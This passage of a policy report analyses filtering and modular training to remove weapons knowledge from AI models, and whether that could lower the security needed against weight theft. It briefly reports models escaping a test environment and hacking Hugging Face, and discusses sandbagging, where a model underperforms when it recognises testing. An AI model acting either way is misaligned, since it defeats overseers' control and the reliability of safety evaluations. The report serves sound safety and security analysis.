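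The more realistic test used the 800-million-parameter models, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on ordinary text, permitted subjects and removed subjects. Unlearning again looked effective until fine-tuning undid most of it.

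GRAM needed a fifth of the computing power that filtering did, because the comparison covered five versions of the model (one with no sensitive subject and four with one subject each) and filtering requires a full training run for every version. A developer that wants only a general and a restricted version would save half the computing power by using GRAM, and branching would save almost as much.

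GRAM also lets developers switch on several modules at once without losing performance, whereas the adapters used in branching usually got worse when combined. Four modules therefore give 16 possible versions from one training run. A company could give a vaccine laboratory only the virology module.

The second advantage is more relevant to weapons filters, which always miss some documents. Roland and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models after removing the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and adapter branching treated the unlabelled text as ordinary, and both had a forget score of 0.85. GRAM scored 0.60, probably because of absorption, but did slightly worse on ordinary text (0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering).

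A forget score of 0.60 is still far from removal. The test may also overstate how well GRAM works, because the unlabelled virology papers were the same kind as the labelled ones. A real classifier tends to miss unusual-looking documents, which a module trained on typical papers might absorb less well.

In the last experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. With both filtering and GRAM, forget scores fell as models grew, while performance on ordinary text held up. They ran the two largest sizes only once. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was out of line with the rest, which they attribute to a change in how they combined batches.

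### The recovery test and other limits

To test recovery, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a removed subject, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes. That was over a fifth as much text as the smallest model's pretraining data had on the subject, and about 0.2% as much as the largest model's had. Larger models resisted recovery better, but the attack on them was also much smaller relative to their pretraining data on the subject. Roland and colleagues describe the attack as one by an adversary with limited resources. They expect that someone with much more text or computing, as a state would have, could recover part of the ability even from a filtered model.

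The GRAM paper also accepts that no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily, and that nobody has tested GRAM at commercial scale. Building it into a commercial training system would take a lot of engineering. The fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a product might blur the separation or strengthen it. All the paper's scores measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a proxy for ability.

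### What companies offered vetted users in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both give vetted users something that the public cannot have, but only some of these versions have weights of their own.

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as two configurations of one model, so a thief who copied the weights behind Fable would have Mythos too. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity than the public Fable, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. When the previous pair launched in June, a company spokesperson said the difference was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow", according to Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*. That version of Mythos went first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Anthropic's *Claude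 Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and to selected biology researchers.

OpenAI uses both approaches in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Since August 2026, the Blue tier has given approved defenders the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the request screening that ordinary users face, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. The Red tier adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has different weights because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol further for security work to make it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of sensitive requests, compared with 1.5% for the public GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for the Blue tier.

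The test that shows this gap mostly measures willingness, not ability. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol state of the art on cybersecurity tasks when it launched the two tiers. A few weeks earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Shivam, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*). OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests for that testing. The general weights therefore contained a great deal of hacking ability that refusals would normally block.

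OpenAI has offered GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, since April 2026. It built the model on its newest internal models, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The general GPT-5.4 was nearly as good at biological data analysis, scoring 0.732 on the public BixBench test against GPT-Rosalind's 0.751, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. In another test, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks.

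| Version for vetted users | Weights compared with the public model | What theft of the public model gives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | All the ability of the restricted version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | The same | All the ability of the restricted version |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Different, through further training | Much of the ability, behind refusals |
| GPT-Rosalind | Different, through further training | Most of the measured ability |

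A developer can reduce what a thief gets only by giving approved users different weights from the public model's, and only if the public model lacks the weapons knowledge. OpenAI's specialised models start from a general model that is already strong in the subject, and are made more skilled or refuse less often. O'Brien's proposal would start from a general model that is weak in the subject.

### What remains to be guarded

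A developer that removed weapons knowledge from its general model would have to protect several things besides the restricted model. Which ones would depend on how it built the two models.

With GRAM, the dangerous ability exists from early in pretraining. The sensitive documents pass through the developer's largest computing cluster, and every saved copy of the unfinished model contains the modules. The developer would therefore need state-level security on that cluster for the whole run, which is a large part of what it hoped to avoid. Pretraining a second, unfiltered model has the same problem. With branching, the main run never uses the sensitive documents, and the developer can do the additional training in a small protected cluster. If the 1% share from the experiments held for a $300 million run, the additional training would cost about $3 million in computing. Branching handles missed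 labels less well than GRAM, but it looks better for protection against theft.

GRAM saves money partly because one set of weights can serve every customer, with modules switched on or off for each request. But a thief who copied those weights could switch on every module. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module's weight up from zero to one restored the ability to the ordinary model's level and left general performance unchanged. To get any protection against theft, the developer has to delete the modules from every copy on its general servers and run the complete set of weights elsewhere.

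The modules are also small. In the 800-million-parameter model, each had 49 million parameters, about 6% of the total. At the same proportion, a module for a trillion-parameter model would have about 60 billion parameters. At one byte each, that is 60 gigabytes, compared with 1,000 for the whole model. A thief could take the shared core from the less protected general servers and would then need to smuggle only the module out of the protected cluster. The stolen module might not work with that core, however, if the developer had fine-tuned the two versions differently after training the core and module together.

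The documents that the filter removed also need protection. Filtering gathers the relevant papers from across the web, which would spare a thief much of the work of finding data for fine-tuning. A developer that only filters can destroy this collection, but one that also builds a restricted model has to keep it and will want it again for the next generation of models. The classifier that found the documents is nearly as sensitive, since a thief could run it over a public copy of the web to find the same documents.

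A state may also try to use the restricted model through an approved user, by stealing a scientist's login or recruiting someone in the laboratory. OpenAI controls access to Daybreak with identity checks, account security, monitoring and legal declarations, according to Shivam. An intruder with an account would be monitored and would not get the weights, but could patiently collect answers and train another model on them. Anthropic watches for this in Fable and redirects suspicious requests to an older model, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*.

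### A smaller target and a marked one

Supporters of a separate restricted model can argue that a small system is easier to defend. There are fewer copies and fewer insiders to guard, and the developer can accept delays and inconvenience that would be intolerable in a product with millions of users. The obvious objection is that spies would know which model is worth stealing and could direct all their effort at one cluster and the few people who run it.

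A rough calculation, with invented numbers, gives a sense of the trade-off. Suppose a company runs its model at 20 sites, and a state has a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one of them. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The chance of theft is 2% with a single site protected equally well. Attackers would know which site to target, but this would cancel the benefit of using one site only if it made theft there about 16 times as likely.

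The real gain would be smaller than calculated because the chances are not independent. An intruder who takes over the company's administrator accounts may reach all 20 sites at once. Having fewer sites would not help at all against such an intruder if the restricted cluster shared those accounts with the rest of the company.

The objection that a separate model shows spies what to target is weaker than it first appears. Without a separate version, every copy of the general model contains the dangerous knowledge, and spies already know that the leading companies' models are worth stealing. Separation removes the knowledge from the copies that are easiest to steal, without giving spies a new target. The objection is stronger for employees than for computers, since a state could concentrate on recruiting or threatening the few dozen people with access. But the company could also vet and watch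 a few dozen people much more closely than thousands.

The argument for a small system depends on the system staying small, and commercial programmes have grown quickly. GPT-Rosalind began as a preview for qualified companies in the United States. In May, OpenAI extended it to vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). By September, eligible organisations worldwide could apply (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026), and in October OpenAI offered sponsored access to universities (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). Each step makes sense for science, but serving more users takes more machines and more staff with access to them.

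It is also hard to isolate a restricted model without making it less useful. The model would be safest on a cluster with no internet connection, which scientists would visit or reach over a dedicated line. But OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT, in its programming tool Codex and through its regular API, along with a plugin that connects its models to more than 50 public databases and tools. A model that drug companies use this way has to run on machines that constantly exchange data with the outside world.

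## Whether a model without weapons knowledge could be exempted from state-level security

A developer might argue that its general model no longer needs nation-state-level security if it has removed weapons knowledge so thoroughly that a state with the stolen weights could neither restore that knowledge nor work around its absence. But the developer would have to show that the removal had worked, and the model's other abilities might require the same protection.

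### Abilities that removal leaves in place

A developer has to protect a set of weights to the highest level that any ability in them calls for:

required security = max(weapons, AI research, cyber, …)

Each of a model's abilities requires some level of security, and the model needs the highest of these levels. Removing texts about weapons from the training data lowers only the level required for weapons knowledge, so it lowers the model's overall requirement only if that level is higher than all the others. In the frameworks of the three largest developers, AI research ability requires at least as much security as weapons knowledge.

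| Framework | Ability other than weapons | Security for that ability | Security for the top weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Speeding up AI progress dramatically (AI R&D-5) | At least ASL-4 | ASL-4, expected |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automating the work of top research teams | Roughly SL4, recommended to the industry | Roughly SL4, recommended to the industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical level in cyber or AI self-improvement | Not yet defined, with a halt to development until it was | The same |
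| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Sharply accelerating AI research, or fully automating it | About SL3, or about SL4 | About SL2 |

In 2025 Anthropic was firmer about AI research than about weapons. It only expected its state-uplift threshold to require ASL-4, but it made ASL-4 security the minimum for AI R&D-5 and thought that more might be necessary. It defined AI R&D-5 by the growth of effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated how fast this had grown each year from 2018 to 2024:

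4.2 (more computing) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

A model would cross the threshold if two years of such growth happened in one, an increase of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. This would require skill in programming and mathematics and a sense of which experiments are worth running, and filtering out weapons texts does not affect these abilities.

The current policy replaces this with a threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. The recommended security must withstand even teams backed by the strongest states, and the safeguards must also cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive.

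The research fields Anthropic lists under this threshold include weapons development, energy, robotics and AI. For now the company tests models only on AI research, where it thinks they are probably strongest. But a model that could do the work of a top research team in many fields would be very valuable to a weapons programme even if its training data had included no papers on pathogens.

Removal may also come too late. Anthropic's safety roadmap calls it plausible that its systems could automate research in this way as soon as early 2027. A filter has to be in place before pretraining, and Anthropic's next frontier run will start in January 2027 at the earliest. Amodei may delay it further if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). By the time that run produced a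 filtered model, the company might already need SL4 for other reasons, in which case removing weapons knowledge would not reduce the security it needs.

That forecast could easily be too early. Anthropic has revised the research threshold twice since February and admits that it has been hard to define. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if the overall pace of AI progress stays constant, even if AI tools do a great deal of the work. If models could replace weapons specialists several years before they could automate research, removing weapons knowledge could be useful for those years. But nothing in the recent record suggests such a long gap. Anthropic's best model remains below CB-2 because of failures of scientific judgement, which an automated researcher would also have to overcome.

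Cyber ability is a trigger at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic listed cyber operations only as something to keep assessing, with no threshold or security level, and Williams and Freund point out that the 2026 rewrite dropped even this. OpenAI's 2025 framework set the Critical level at roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A state that stole the weights would still have the hacking ability, even if OpenAI had filtered all virology papers out of the training data.

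### The burden of proof

Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic wrote that there might be a long period in which it could not rule out the risk, even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. A model under ASL-3 safeguards also needed a further assessment to confirm that it did not need ASL-4.

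Anthropic had to argue that it had considered every threat that mattered, provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, test what a realistic attacker could get out of it, and forecast how results might change before the next round of tests. It also had to explain the test results and check that a low score reflected the model's ability and not a flaw in the test. Filtering the training data helps with this explanation, since the developer can say that the model fails because it never saw the material.

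In February 2026 Anthropic described the problem behind its rewrite as a "zone of ambiguity," in which its quick biology tests could not establish whether risk was low or high. Laboratory trials did not resolve this, partly because more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, and found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

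A filtered model fails the quick tests of factual knowledge, but its low score is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from an unfiltered model. In an ordinary model, factual knowledge and research skill tend to rise together because both improve with more training, so a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to be good at planning work on them. Filtering lowers factual knowledge on purpose and leaves most of the research skill in place. The developer would therefore have to rely on long, realistic tasks with search tools and expert users, which are the slow trials that left Anthropic uncertain.

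### Why absence is hard to show

One successful attempt proves that a model has an ability, while failed attempts only limit how likely success can be. Suppose a team using the model has a chance p of completing a dangerous task, and n independent teams all fail. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

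If all 30 teams in a trial fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failed teams, which is too many for a trial in which experts work for weeks. The calculation also applies only to teams like those in the trial, and a state laboratory may have better people or a better idea of how to use the model.

A model may also do worse on a test than it could. Refusals can look like ignorance, which is why Anthropic's 2025 policy required testing on versions without safety training. An unfamiliar question format can hide knowledge, as Qi and colleagues found with TAR. Researchers also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, perhaps because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists two related limitations of its case on misalignment: models may be aware of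 being tested more often than the company believes, and relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. That case concerns models acting against their developers, but the same doubts apply to a low score in biology.

The usual remedy for sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on the task, which tends to bring out ability it was holding back. This test is less informative for a filtered model, because fine-tuning on weapons biology also teaches weapons biology. If the score rises, the developer can't easily tell whether the model was hiding knowledge or has just learned it. Training on related harmless subjects is a better check because it doesn't teach the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on unrelated text, the biology scores stayed the same.

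For a developer seeking an exemption, filtering has an advantage over unlearning because it leaves records of what went into the training data, whereas the evidence for unlearning comes only from how the model behaves. These records aren't enough on their own to show that a model lacks weapons knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that performed best on their test set produced a model with no less weapons knowledge than the unfiltered one.

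### The claims a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, and Anthropic has drawn on it since 2024. The misalignment part of its August 2026 risk report rests on eight numbered claims, most with a judgement such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely". One claim is that the company has considered enough threats. No developer appears to have published an equivalent argument for a filtered model, but one would need roughly the following claims.

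| Claim | Main evidence so far | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contained almost none of the relevant material | A blocklist caught 98% of relevant documents in a labelled test set | Plausible, but nobody has measured the misses in a full corpus |
| The finished model lacks the dangerous ability | Small filtered models score near chance when they can't see the answer options | Good for facts in small models, untested on long tasks |
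| A state could not restore the ability at an acceptable cost | Researchers restored it in small models for a couple of hundred dollars at most | The evidence points the other way |
| Documents and search would not fill the gap | Small filtered models nearly matched an unfiltered one when given the right abstract | Fails for facts, untested for judgement |
| General skill alone would not replace a scarce specialist | Claude Mythos 5.2 still makes pervasive errors of judgement | Holds for now, and will weaken as models improve |
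| No other ability calls for the same security | Anthropic thinks automated research is plausible from early 2027 | Probably holds only for a short time |
| The developer protects every version that has the knowledge | Several versions for vetted users share their weights with the public model | Not yet true of current products |

The case for an exemption needs all seven claims to hold. If they were independent, a developer that was 90% sure of each would be only about 48% sure of all seven (0.9⁷). They are not fully independent, since a model with excellent judgement would undermine several at once. A developer could do without some of the claims by arguing only that a thief would gain no more from the stolen model than from teaching the same material to an open-weight one. That avoids having to prove that recovering the knowledge is expensive, but it means admitting that both routes are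 dangerous.

Anthropic allows this kind of comparative argument but sets extra requirements for it. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on safety policy, must also explicitly approve the risk report.

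Outsiders would have trouble checking a safety case for removal. Anthropic must bring in an external reviewer only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and omits important information. A claim that filtering had kept a model below CB-2 would not trigger a review, although the Trust could ask for one. The developer would also have good reason to keep the details secret, because a full account of what the filter removed would help anyone trying to restore that knowledge. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic will in effect be assessing its own work, and it could share its evidence on this subject with very few people.

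### What the frameworks and the European code say about removal

Most frameworks assess a model's ability without its safeguards, so that a developer can't cite a classifier as evidence that the underlying model is harmless. Filtering weapons knowledge out of the training data doesn't fit neatly into this split between ability and safeguards. It is a safeguard, but it prevents the model from gaining the ability, so unlike other safeguards it lowers the assessed ability.

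Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, refusals and classifiers did not lower a model's measured ability, but filtering could, to the extent that its effect survived the fine-tuning and tools a realistic attacker would use. The policy did not exempt filtered models from any requirement, including full testing, which Anthropic required for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, or after six months of improvements in how it was used.

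The 2026 policy leaves more room for an exemption because Anthropic no longer lists the controls for each future level of ability. The blogger thezvi describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. A developer could include the removal of weapons knowledge in the strong argument about theft that the policy recommends, which is the nearest thing to an exemption in any of the frameworks. The weakness, as Anthropic concedes, is that developers may have very different ideas of what a good assessment looks like. In practice, the developer would decide whether its own argument was strong enough.

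OpenAI's 2025 framework also called for tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse, and it assessed safeguards separately. Google DeepMind based its security recommendations on the capabilities a model reaches and did not lower them for limits the developer had placed on the model. Meta came closest to judging risk after mitigation. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) allowed it to release a high-risk model once mitigations had brought the risk down to moderate. Removing weapons knowledge could therefore have allowed Meta to publish a model. For models at its critical level, Meta promised to guard against theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

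The European Union's AI Act leaves the details for the most capable general models to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists filtering training data as an example mitigation. Companies that sign must set a security goal that takes the model's abilities into account and covers insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers they expect. They may exempt a model from the security commitment only if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A frontier model with its weapons biology removed would still be far more capable overall than the open alternatives, so it would not qualify. The code also requires companies to assess cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, none of which depends on weapons texts.

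A company could still argue that removing weapons knowledge justifies a more modest security goal under the code, but a regulator might ask for more evidence than the company would ask of itself.

### Filtering as a reason to publish the weights

Some developers have gone beyond lighter security and used data filtering to support publishing their models' weights. O'Brien and colleagues argue that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only when users access a model through an interface the developer monitors, which leaves open-weight developers with few options besides filtering the training data. The developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left viral data out of their training sets for this reason.

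The most thoroughly tested example among language models is OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025. OpenAI removed some CBRN material from the pretraining data, then tested what an attacker could do with the published weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used its own training methods to train the model on biology tasks with web browsing. This covered the two main ways around a filter, further training and search. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's High threshold. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models.

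A safety case for a filtered model would need this kind of test, although a state might spend longer on it. However, the conclusion rested mainly on the model's modest general ability and on what the public could already download. OpenAI did not have to show that filtering alone had made the difference, and it could not have shown this from its tests without an unfiltered version for comparison. The same argument would not work for a company's most capable model, which would be well ahead of anything the public could download and is also the model a state would most want to steal.

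GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes the more modest claim that filtering in biological models slows or deters adversaries but does not block them outright. It also discusses language models that help people remove such safeguards. If a coding agent can set up the fine-tuning, an amateur needs less skill to undo a filter, which narrows the gap between amateurs and states.

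### Whether developers still have a reason to try

Since the 2026 rewrite, crossing CB-2 no longer threatens to stop Anthropic's work, so the company has much less reason to keep a model below the threshold. Removing weapons knowledge still sacrifices as much science as before.

Anthropic's plans are consistent with this. The public version of its roadmap, last updated in October 2026, has no goal for removing knowledge from models, but it has a large goal for hardening the company's systems by July 2027. It also records progress on isolated computing environments. In May the company doubted these would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in them in the near future. According to Mathur, Anthropic is also moving research into secure environments to keep its algorithms secret, which removing knowledge from models can't do.

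The softer commitments also give Anthropic less reason to exaggerate what a filter does. But the company also has less reason to pay for the large experiment that would show whether filtering works at commercial scale.

Amodei has proposed that regulators should be able to block a model's release, and even its training or use inside the company, if they judge the risks unacceptable, Mathur reports. If a law gave regulators that power and tied SL4 to weapons ability, companies that fell short of SL4 would again have a strong incentive to remove weapons knowledge. The effect would depend heavily on how the law defined weapons ability. If the definition were based on test questions, companies could benefit from filters that merely lower scores. If it were based on what a well-funded team could do with the stolen weights, removal would count only if it survived fine-tuning and search.

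No level of security can protect weights that a developer publishes, so open-weight developers' reasons for filtering don't depend on what Anthropic or OpenAI has promised about theft. This makes them more likely than the closed companies to keep developing filtering.
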